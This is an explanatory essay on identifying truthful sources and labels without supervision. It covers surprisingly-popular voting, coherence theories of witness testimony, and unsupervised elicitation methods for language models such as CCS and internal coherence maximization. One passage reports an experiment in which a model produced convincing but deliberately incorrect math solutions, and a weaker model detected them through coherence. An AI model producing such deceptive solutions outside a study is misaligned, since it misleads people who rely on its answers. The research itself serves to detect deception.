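Many contested claims have only two possible answers, but a reader can sometimes ask for more detail, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure instead of whether it works. If the drug does work, sources that measured the effect should report similar numbers, and sources that guessed should not. However, sources that say the drug has no effect also agree on a number, zero, and sources can copy a wrong estimate as easily as a right one.

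### Surprisingly popular answers

When most people share a misconception, a minority may know both the right answer and that few others know it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this second kind of knowledge in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask people to answer a question and predict how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

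Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes", because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who say "no" expect to be in the minority. On average, people therefore overestimate the "yes" vote, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

The rule has a short proof for two possible answers. Let v be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and v′ the share who would vote for it if it were incorrect. People vote for an answer when their evidence favors it, so v is larger than v′. A person who gives the correct answer a probability of r predicts a vote of

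r · v + (1 − r) · v′,

which is less than v unless r is 1. Averaging over people, the correct answer gets more votes than predicted, as long as not everyone is certain of it. In one illustration, 90 percent of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 percent say so when it is not. Everyone's prediction then lies between 60 and 90 percent, the actual vote is 60 percent, and "no" wins despite being the minority answer.

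Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues prove that any answer could still be correct, even given an unlimited number of votes and perfectly calculated confidences. The table shows their example, which compares Philadelphia with Columbia, the actual capital of South Carolina. The respondents are ideal reasoners who start with different background knowledge about the two cities.

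| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote "no" | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" vote predicted by those who vote "yes" | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" vote predicted by those who vote "no" | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidences are identical, so any method that uses only these must give both questions the same answer and get one wrong. The predictions differ, and the actual vote of 67 percent was lower than predicted for Philadelphia and higher than predicted for Columbia.

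This weakens the better-than-chance assumption but does not remove it. The majority may be wrong, but people must still be more likely to vote for an answer when it is true than when it is false. If everyone misread the evidence in the same way, the rule would select the wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues therefore claim only that the rule selects the best answer given the available evidence.

They tested the rule on 490 yes/no items about state capitals, general knowledge, whether dermatologists judged skin lesions benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge, where most people predicted a nearly even split, which gave the rule little information to use. On the 290 items with confidence ratings, the rule made 24.2 percent fewer errors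 than a vote weighted by confidence and 22.2 percent fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

The votes on artworks show a bias that adding voters cannot fix. Each voter takes into account that few works of art sell for over $30,000, so the tally counts the same background knowledge once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for that verdict from 50 to about 25 percent.

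### Predictions in ordinary text

Writers sometimes predict what others think, using phrases such as "contrary to popular belief" or "as everyone knows". But they seldom give a percentage, and they mention common opinion mostly to contradict it. In the example, half the evidence comes from people who think Philadelphia is the capital and expect others to agree. In ordinary writing, those people would just mention "the state capital, Philadelphia" without saying that they expect agreement. When writers take a claim for granted, they expect readers to accept it, which is also a kind of prediction. Turning that prediction into a number would require a model of when writers think a claim needs an argument.

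Poor predictions can also make the rule favor fringe beliefs. Suppose 5 percent of people say the Moon landings were faked. The other 95 percent predict that 3 percent will say so, and the believers predict 20 percent. The average prediction is 3.9 percent, so "faked" is more popular than predicted and the rule selects it. Real respondents, unlike ideal ones, may underestimate the believers in this way, especially if the two groups rarely read each other.

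One can also estimate the predictions from the answers. If two sources often agree, one's answer helps predict the other's. Ai and colleagues do this with language models' answers to many questions. They prove that, on average, the surprisingly popular rule then favors the correct answer no more strongly than a majority vote does. They suggest that language models have fewer systematic biases for the rule to correct than human crowds do.

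A simpler reason is that predicting votes from correlations always favors the majority when the models are equally accurate. Suppose ten models each have an accuracy of 0.8, so any two agree with probability 0.68, and seven answer "yes". The predicted number of "yes" votes is 7 × 0.68 + 3 × 0.32 = 5.72, and "yes" wins because seven is more than that. The correlations measure only how often the models agree in general, whereas the people who know about Harrisburg also know that this particular question misleads others. Correlations between answers are also the same in the reversed solution, so they cannot exclude it.

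Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, look for that kind of knowledge in written answers. A language model, which can be small and weak, predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing another participant's. If A is the answer that it predicts and B is the answer that it sees, the author of B scores

log P(A given B) − log P(A).

The idea is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, but people who make those mistakes can't work out the solution. Scores from a model with only 135 million parameters were good enough to retrain a deliberately corrupted model with 8 billion parameters and restore most of its lost truthfulness.

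An author who explains both the right answer and the usual mistake would score well by this standard, and such authors exist on the web. Qiu and colleagues also prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning no participant gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof requires either participants who share the same prior beliefs or many participants with varied beliefs. But it covers only whether people report what they believe, and those beliefs can be wrong. If everyone reversed every yes/no answer and the predicting model expected this, no score would change. A committed conspiracy theorist can also predict quite well what doctors will say.

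### Truthfulness as a condition of meaning

Some philosophers have argued that a language could not exist if its speakers were mostly wrong or insincere. David Lewis held that a community speaks a language only if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language, meaning that people try to say only what is true in it and believe what others say. Donald Davidson argued that someone interpreting an unknown language has to assume that its speakers are right about most things, because there is otherwise no way to connect their sentences to the world. This assumption is known as the principle of charity.

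These arguments rule out a reversal of all text. If everyone said "it is raining" exactly when it was dry, the sentence would mean that it was dry. Flipping every statement by every author would likewise change what the statements mean without changing the facts.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turn a version of this idea into a theorem. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. In their simplest model, a speaker chooses at random among all the sentences that they believe, with stopping as one more option. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly when

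p(xy) = p(xx).

Suppose speakers can say only "John has a cat" or "John has at least two cats". A third of them believe he has no cat, a third that he has one, and a third that he has two. Speakers in the last group have three options at each step, so a text begins with "at least two cats" followed by "a cat" with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.037. "At least two cats" said twice has the same probability, so "at least two cats" entails "a cat". "A cat" followed by "at least two cats" also has probability 0.037, but "a cat" said twice has probability 0.120, because speakers who believe he has one cat can say it too. Having a cat therefore does not entail having two.

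Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove a similar result for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief. Their equation compares how likely y is after x with how likely y is after itself:

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end),

where "end" means that the text stops there. Estimating these probabilities by counting takes a great deal of text. They calculate that four-word sentences would need about 10 billion training sentences, roughly as many as OpenAI used for its 2020 model GPT-3, and ten-word sentences about ten million times more.

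A language model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, which may avoid the need for counting. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried this with models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* A test based on the equation detected entailment well above chance on several standard datasets, but in the opposite direction from the theory. Entailed sentences were more likely to come next, although the theory says informative speakers should avoid saying what they have already implied. The researchers attribute this to repetition. In a sample of news articles, nearly 2 percent of sentences were entailed by the five before them, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 by a rough estimate from the theory.

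The probabilities contained information about meaning, but a false assumption about speakers gave it the wrong sign. The researchers could see this because people had already labeled the sentence pairs, and they would not have found the mistake using an unlabeled corpus of claims.

Even where the theorem holds, it can't be used to tell which speakers are right. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen note that their speakers only have to believe what they say, and the theorem allows any distribution of beliefs that gives every possible situation some probability. A corpus by sincere believers in a flat Earth and a corpus by astronomers would both show that "the Earth is flat" entails "the Earth is not a sphere".

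Truthfulness mainly determines what common words mean. People who claim that vaccines cause autism and people who deny it use "vaccine" and "cause" in the same way in thousands of other sentences. We could make the claim true by reinterpreting "cause", but then those other sentences would be false. The two groups can disagree only because the meanings are settled, but those meanings don't determine which group is right.

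A reader could try to extend the result from everyday claims to contested ones. If one type of author is right about 99 percent of everyday claims and another about 95 percent, the reader might trust the first type on contested claims too. This would identify a truthful type without labels, but it assumes that authors who are careful about everyday claims are also accurate about contested ones. That can be false, since a meticulous engineer may hold a false theory of medicine. If accuracy on contested claims is unrelated to accuracy on everyday ones, the reversed solution is still possible for the contested claims only.

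### Judging sources by one's own beliefs

We often judge strangers by whether what they say fits what we already believe. If someone says the Earth is flat, we may consider a flat Earth very slightly more likely and the speaker much less reliable. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, call this expectation-based updating and compare it with other ways of estimating how good evidence is. Their simulations use a rule by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which each report changes both the listener's belief in the claim and their trust in the source.

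The table applies Olsson's rule to a source that keeps making the same claim. Trust is the listener's estimate of the probability that the source is right. It starts at 0.67, with considerable uncertainty.

| Reports that the claim is true | Belief, if it starts at 50% | Trust | Belief, if it starts at 10% | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.67 | 10% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.67 | 18% | 0.55 |
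| 2 | 80% | 0.70 | 21% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.75 | 19% | 0.41 |

The listener who starts out neutral ends up believing the source and trusting it more, whether the source always tells the truth or always lies. The skeptical listener's trust falls below 0.5 after two reports, and this listener then treats each later report as evidence against the claim. If the claim is true, an honest source's later reports make this listener believe it less. Two people can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same reports without wanting to deceive themselves.

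In the 2018 simulations, a listener received ten reports from one source about one claim. Hahn and colleagues varied the source's accuracy and the share of claims that were true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Listeners who started out neutral and updated their trust were hardly more accurate than listeners who kept it at 0.66 throughout. Neither kind could recognize a consistent liar. Olsson's rule can represent a source that is always wrong, but a listener who begins with some trust never reaches that conclusion, because the lies shape the beliefs the listener uses to judge them.

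In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn and colleagues later placed such agents in networks of 30, 60 or 90, where they tried to find out whether a single claim was true. Each agent occasionally received an observation from the world that was right 55, 66 or 75 percent of the time. Agents who were more than 80 percent sure of the answer sometimes told their neighbors. For comparison, every agent had a double that received the same observations but did not communicate. The researchers ran each setting 100 times, with 50 steps per run.

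Updating trust again made little difference to accuracy. Communication improved accuracy when the observations were good but could reduce it when they were poor. The clearest effect was on polarization, which the researchers defined as at least one agent being over 99.9 percent certain that the claim was true while another was equally certain that it was false. Agents with fixed trust who did not communicate never polarized. Updating trust led to some polarization, communication led to more, and combining them could produce more than the sum of their separate effects. Larger networks also polarized more, but they were not systematically more or less accurate.

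These agents considered a single claim and treated their neighbors as independent, which makes the problem look harder than it is in a corpus where each source makes many claims. The summary published with the simulation code, *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, reports that the strategy fails systematically under unfavorable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when background knowledge is accurate enough.

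A reader's own beliefs are accurate enough to rank sources if they are better than chance, the same condition that the one named source has to meet. Suppose the reader is right about 80 percent of yes/no claims, and the reader's errors are unrelated to those of the sources. Over many claims, a source that is right 90 percent of the time will agree with the reader on about 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of them, and a source that is right 60 percent of the time will agree on about 56 percent, so the reader ranks the two correctly. If the reader is right only 40 percent of the time, the figures are 42 and 48 percent, and the worse source looks better. A reader who took those beliefs from one of the sources will also overrate that source, however accurate the beliefs are.

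## Whether consistency marks out the truth

A reader without reliable beliefs to judge sources by could look at how well claims fit together. True statements cannot contradict each other because they describe the same world, but false ones often do, so perhaps the claims that best support each other are the true ones. Philosophers have long debated a version of this idea called coherentism, which holds that a belief is justified if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). Critics object that a system can be coherent without any connection to the world, and that incompatible systems can be equally coherent. The reversed solution is an extreme case of the second problem, since it fits yes/no answers exactly as well as the true solution.

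### Agreeing witnesses

The philosopher C. I. Lewis defended a modest version of the idea in 1946. He argued that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because a false witness could have told so many other stories. Suppose a crime has 100 equally likely suspects, one of whom is John. Each witness names the culprit with probability 0.1 and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. A witness is then 11 times as likely to name John if John is guilty as if he is innocent. One witness who names John raises the probability that John is guilty from 1 to 10 percent, two raise it to 55 percent, and three raise it to 93 percent.

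Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that the witnesses need no credibility of their own as long as they are independent. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that this is false under the usual definition of independence. Let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that a claim A is true, and suppose that they are conditionally independent given A and given its negation ¬A. A report is worthless by itself if P(A | E₁) = P(A), which means that the witness is equally likely to make it whether or not A is true. For two worthless reports,

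P(E₁, E₂ | A) / P(E₁, E₂ | ¬A) = [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | ¬A)] · [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | ¬A)] = 1 · 1 = 1,

so the agreement leaves the probability of A where it was. In the example, two witnesses who pick suspects at random will both name John once in 10,000 cases, whether he is guilty or not. The coincidence is striking, but it is not evidence. If each report has even a little value, both ratios exceed 1 and their product is larger than either. Agreement can therefore increase credibility that the witnesses already have, but it cannot create any.

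That conclusion depends on the definition of independence. Michael Huemer, who published the first argument of this kind in 1997, later decided that conditional independence does not capture what we ordinarily mean by independent witnesses. Gregory Wheeler similarly replied to Olsson that Olsson's negative results depend on the independence conditions in his model.

Suppose all the witnesses belong to one family. With probability 0.01 they all name the culprit, and with probability 0.99 they protect the culprit by each naming an innocent suspect at random. One report against John is no evidence of his guilt, because a witness names him with probability 0.01 whether he is guilty or innocent. But two witnesses both name him with probability 0.01 if he is guilty and only 0.0001 if he is innocent, so their agreement raises the probability of his guilt from 1 to 50 percent. A third witness raises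 it to 99 percent. Agreement is evidence here even though a single report is not, because the witnesses either all tell the truth or all lie, which means their reports are not conditionally independent.

Consistency marks out the truth only because the liars fail to coordinate. If they agreed in advance on one innocent suspect, the probability would stay at 1 percent no matter how many reports matched. A reader who sees only the matching reports cannot tell the two families apart.

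### Why no measure of coherence tracks truth

Perhaps coherence is still a good guide when the witnesses are independent and have some credibility. Testing this requires a way to measure coherence. One measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. It equals 1 whenever the witnesses say exactly the same thing. Another, by Tomoji Shogenji, is

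P(A and B) / (P(A) · P(B)),

which compares how often two claims are true together with how often they would be if they were unrelated. If two witnesses both name John, Shogenji's measure is 100 when there are 100 suspects and 2 when there are only two.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of this kind can be both informative and always right. They assumed that the witnesses are conditionally independent, all have some credibility, and are equally reliable in the cases being compared. Even under these favorable conditions, the more coherent set of claims is sometimes less likely to be true.

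A version of the suspect example illustrates Olsson's argument. Each witness either knows the culprit or picks a suspect at random, and two witnesses both name John. The table gives the probability that he is guilty.

| Chance that a witness knows the culprit | 100 suspects | 2 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 90% |
| 5% | 28% | 55% |

Shogenji's measure ranks the agreement among 100 suspects higher, which is right in the first row and wrong in the second. A measure with the opposite ranking would be wrong in the first row. A measure that gives both agreements the same value avoids the error only because it doesn't rank them.

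One could object that the two columns start from different prior probabilities. Bovens and Hartmann's proof removes that difference. Take a set of three claims, each reported by one witness. Let aₖ be the prior probability that exactly k of the claims are false. Let x be the probability that a witness makes a claim when it is false, divided by the probability that the witness makes it when it is true. Once all three reports are in, the probability that all three claims are true is

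a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³).

Suppose two sets of claims each have a 10 percent chance of being entirely true. The first has a 90 percent chance of containing two falsehoods. The second has a 20 percent chance of containing one falsehood and a 70 percent chance of being entirely false. If good witnesses (x = 0.1) report the claims, the first set is more likely to be true, at 92 percent compared with 83 percent for the second. If the witnesses are poor (x = 0.5), the second set is more likely to be true, at 35 percent compared with 31 percent for the first. A set's coherence depends only on the probabilities of its claims, so it does not change with x. Any measure of coherence therefore ranks the two sets wrongly in at least one of these cases.

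These theorems rule out a universal rule, but coherence may still be a useful rule of thumb. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, almost all the established measures of coherence were right in most cases. Other philosophers reply that a fair comparison should hold more factors fixed. Stefan Schubert has pointed out the risk that, with enough factors fixed, coherence tracks truth by definition.

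When we want to identify reliable authors, the reliability of the witnesses matters more than the truth of any one story. Olsson and Schubert found in 2007 that some coherence measures do track witness reliability in a simple standard case. In the suspect example, if each witness has a 50 percent chance of knowing the culprit, agreement raises that chance to 98 percent when there are 100 suspects but only to 60 percent when there are two. If the chance starts at 5 percent, agreement raises it to 24 percent with 100 suspects and hardly changes it with two. Agreement is more striking with 100 suspects, and it is better evidence of reliability at both starting chances, although it is not always better evidence of guilt. In 2012, however, Schubert proved that no measure of coherence tracks reliability in general either.

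### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have tried the same idea on language models. A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, which may represent whether a statement is true even when the model's answers are wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched for such a representation without labels. They reasoned that truth obeys rules of logic that few other features do.

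Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both, and subtracts the average for all "Yes" texts and for all "No" texts, so that the answer word itself has less influence. A probe, which is a simple formula with adjustable weights, then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1. Call the results p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of two terms:

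consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²,

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from making the first term zero by outputting 0.5 every time.

Neither term shows which side is true. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, the terms are 0 and 0.01, and swapping the two numbers changes neither term. In general, replacing every probability with one minus itself never changes the first term, and doesn't change the second when p⁺ and p⁻ add up to one. Otherwise the second term slightly favors low numbers, which later researchers corrected. Burns and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by scoring the probe both ways and keeping the higher accuracy, which uses the correct labels to make one choice.

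They also proposed a way to choose the true side without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should produce a falsehood. The side where the joined statement lands is therefore the false one. This could exclude the reversed solution, which would count a true statement joined to a false one as true. But someone with a consistent false theory also uses "and" correctly, so the test cannot distinguish the truth from what that person believes.

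CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, after adjusting for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. The activations therefore contained information about the correct answers, and CCS recovered a good part of it without labels. But a simpler method was almost as accurate, at 70.1 percent. It uses neither consistency term and finds only the direction in which the paired activations differ most.

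### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the two terms do not favor truth over other features. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, p⁺ can be set to 1 and p⁻ to 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it does not. The probabilities then add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms are zero. With 20 questions, more than a million different sets of answers achieve this perfect score. The terms compare each question only with its own negation, so the answers to different questions do not have to be consistent with each other.

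The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, because a probe can use only what the activations represent. Farquhar and colleagues argue that training will find whichever suitable feature is most prominent, and they tested this by having probes classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They added a sentence giving the randomly chosen opinion ("positive" or "negative") of a character named Alice, whom they described as an expert everyone copies. In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, probes trained with CCS then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. The researchers note that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the proposed answer, rather than her opinion itself.

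A subtler version asked for the topic of a text without stating Alice's opinion on it. Instead, the examples explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on company texts but stayed accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. Simpler methods without the consistency terms mostly gave the correct answers here.

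Alice is effectively an author type with a coherent error, and her beliefs follow the rules of negation just as consistently as the truth does. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter logical tests to have the same weakness, because a model of internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

### Internal coherence maximization

CCS checks each question separately. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for a complete set of labels that fit each other. Given many claims xᵢ, their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for true/false labels yᵢ that maximize

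α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other claims and their labels) − (number of contradictions),

where P is the probability that a pretrained language model assigns and α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The first part, called mutual predictability, is high if the model could guess each label after seeing the rest. The second counts violations of simple rules, for instance that two different answers to a math problem cannot both be right.

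Trying every set of labels would take too long, so the search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, it selects a claim, gives it the model's most probable label given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the resulting labels and compared their accuracy with that of models trained on external labels.

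| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school math problems | 67% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 63% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 53% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The outside labels were correct answers in the first two rows and individual people's judgments in the third. ICM nearly matched the correct answers and did better than the human judgments. CCS trailed even though its figures are for the better of the two directions.

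ICM can also recover hidden properties other than truth. With a prompt about which of two blog posts a man had written, it reached 79.7 percent accuracy, almost the same as training on the correct answers (80.5 percent). Human judges were about 60 percent accurate. The same search found truth in one task and the author's gender in another because the prompts specified different properties.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun and created pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". They counted that poem as the better one, but the prompt didn't mention this preference. ICM did no better than random guessing. Always choosing the poem that mentions the sun is simple and perfectly consistent, but the model did not already associate mentioning the sun with good poetry. ICM could fail to identify a true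 but unfamiliar theory for the same reason, if the model had never learned to associate that theory with the word "true".

### Tests with features more prominent than truth

The benchmarks in these studies may make the problem look easier than it is. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that such datasets usually have no feature more prominent than truth, contain about equal numbers of true and false claims, and include only questions with definite answers. They built datasets that lack each of these advantages, and tested CCS, other probes and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They did not test ICM, but they included a related method that needs less computation, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels.

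In one test, the model had to choose which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. The researchers added a distracting feature to one solution, chosen at random.

| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's opinion that agrees with one solution | a drop of more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra exclamation points and question marks | within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | within 2 points |

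Punctuation and tense are just as consistent as the professor's opinion, and none of the three is related to the correct answer. Their effects probably differ because the model represents the professor's opinion more prominently than the other two.

A test with real political statements is closer to the problem of sorting authors. Each statement had two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers followed it. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly every method's answers still followed political leaning more closely than the facts. Only combinations of many probes did better. Political leaning was also the strongest pattern in how Community Notes raters agreed with each other, and it appears to be similarly prominent in a language model's activations.

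The methods also had problems on the other tests. In one, they had to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing examples that were 99 or 100 percent safe. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. No method exceeded 0.75 except one that had learned from labeled examples of a much easier task, and it did well only with the larger model. Another test mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident in judging the opinions true or false as they were in judging the math.

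These results come from fairly small models, and a stronger one might distinguish facts from politics more clearly. But the results still show that success on standard benchmarks does not carry over to subjects where something other than truth dominates.

### Coherence as compression

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods can work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

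χ = log₂ P(first answer) + log₂ P(second answer, given the first) + …,

where P comes from a pretrained model, or more generally from any prior. The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set, and −χ is the number of bits needed to write the set down in the most efficient code. Coherent answers are therefore answers that the prior makes easy to compress. ICM maximizes a close relative of this quantity, in which each answer depends on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

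Considering answers together can give a different result from considering them one at a time. In an example from the paper, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 percent split evenly between mustard and some other sauce on burgers and, independently, between ketchup and some other sauce on fries. Mustard is therefore more common than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on fries, by 35 percent to 30 in each case. But only 17.5 percent of people choose mustard with ketchup, so the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both.

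Favoring the most coherent set of answers can help a truthful minority. Suppose 30 percent of authors are right 95 percent of the time on 20 yes/no questions, and the other 70 percent are right only 30 percent of the time, with independent errors. On every question, 50.5 percent of authors give the wrong answer, so a majority vote gets all 20 wrong. But a random author gives the complete set of correct answers with probability 0.11 and the complete set of wrong ones with probability 0.0006, so the correct set is by far the most coherent. If the 70 percent instead gave one false theory's answers 95 percent of the time, a random author would give that theory's complete set with probability 0.25, and the false set would be the most coherent.

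Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence works as a form of regularization, a penalty on complicated answers that prevents a method from fitting its examples too closely. Suppose that N randomly chosen answers in the set have been checked. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on the checked answers differs from the accuracy on the whole set by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)].

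With 10,000 checked answers and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most 10 percentage points for a set that takes 100 bits to describe, and 32 points for one that takes 1,000 bits. The theorem concerns how well a known accuracy generalizes, so applying it requires checked answers, and it does not imply that a short description is true.

A second theorem shows that the best guarantee of this kind comes from the prior closest to the distribution that produces the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available. They note that the theorem concerns a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and that they have not compared coherence with other penalties in experiments. However, pretraining approximates the distribution of what people write on the web, which matches the distribution of correct answers only on subjects where people mostly write the truth.

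In one of the paper's experiments, coherence revealed deception that direct judgment missed. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for honest solutions to advanced math problems and for solutions that were incorrect but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters, too weak to follow the math, assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it judged them separately. But related honest solutions made each other more predictable than related deceptive ones did. A body of work built on one consistent false theory would be a harder test than errors produced on request.

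### Where the information about truth comes from

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method would find any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that the pretrained model already assigns low probability to most such theories, and that this provides the supervision. The search uses no labels, but the model has learned from a vast amount of human text. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether this is enough to identify the truth.

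An example from Wen and colleagues shows how the pretrained model favors the true labels when logic alone does not. Its four claims are that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. Labeling only the second and fourth claims true is logically consistent, and so is labeling only the first and third true. The first labeling scores higher only because the model has already learned what people mean by "harmless" and "true".

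That preference is strong enough to overcome wrong starting labels: when Wen and colleagues began the search with every label wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. If a set of labels and its reversal had scored equally, those starting labels should have led the search to the reversed solution. Removing the rules of logic made results only moderately worse for common misconceptions. For helpfulness and harmlessness the rules were essential, because without them the search almost always gave every claim the same label. The rules exclude such uninformative solutions, but what the model has already learned determines which of the remaining solutions scores highest.

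The method's errors support the same conclusion. ICM's labels were more useful for prompting a model than correct labels to which the researchers had added the same number of random errors. They suspect this is because ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, a search for coherence would tend to preserve a misconception that the model has learned thoroughly.

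These methods succeed when the pretrained model already favors true answers on the subject, and when truth is the most prominent concept that fits the prompt. The first condition corresponds to the slight credibility that C. I. Lewis required of his witnesses. Many weak tendencies toward the truth can combine into accurate labels, but only if the model already has them. Both conditions can hold for school math and fail for politics. Canavan and colleagues warn that a user with no correct answers to compare with may not notice the failure.

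## What a few checked statements add

A few checked statements, which someone has shown to be true or false without relying on the text, are enough to reveal that a method has found the wrong feature.

### Choosing between two solutions

Suppose the text has already separated the types, and two solutions remain. In one, a certain type is right 90 percent of the time. In the other, the reversed solution, it is right 10 percent of the time. If both are equally likely at first and a checked statement by this type proves true, the odds in favor of the first solution become

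0.9 / 0.1 = 9 to 1.

Three true statements give odds of 9³ = 729 to 1. A false statement divides the odds by 9, so two true statements and one false one give odds of 9 to 1. The reversed solution flips all the types together, so checking one type also settles the others.

Types that are only slightly better than chance need many more checks. The last column shows the number of checks needed for the majority result to point to the wrong solution less than 1 percent of the time.

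| Accuracy, or its reverse | Odds after one true statement | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 5 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 4 to 1 | 13 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 1.5 to 1 | about 130 |
| 0.55 or 0.45 | 1.2 to 1 | about 540 |

The choice of question to check also matters. Suppose three independent sources have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in one solution, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the reversed one. If all three say "yes" and the true answer is "yes", the odds in favor of the first solution go from even to 0.504 to 0.006, or 84 to 1. If the first source says "yes" and the others say "no", the odds stay close to even whatever the true answer is. A checker with little time should therefore choose questions on which the sources agree.

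*Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of methods that combine labeled and unlabeled data, describes a general version of this result. Castelli and Cover proved in 1995 that if unlabeled data identify a mixture of two classes, the remaining error falls exponentially with the number of labeled examples. In the first row of the table, the chance of choosing the wrong solution is 10 percent after one check, 2.8 percent after three and 0.9 percent after five. *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples When the Model Is Imperfect* calls identifiable mixtures the simplest and best understood case, but says most realistic data should not be expected to fit it.

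### Why more checks may be necessary

If reliability varies by subject, each subject can have its own reversed solution and needs its own checks. With ten subjects, three checks in each, and an accuracy of 0.9 or 0.1 for every type, the chance of getting at least one subject backwards is 25 percent. Seven checks per subject reduce this to about 3 percent. That is still only 70 checks in total, but someone has to know the boundaries between subjects.

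There may also be many types to name. If a checker picks statements at random from ten equally common types, they need 29 statements on average to see every type at least once. With a thousand types, they need about 7,500. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which the number of draws grows as K log K for K types. A checker who can choose whose statements to check avoids most of these checks.

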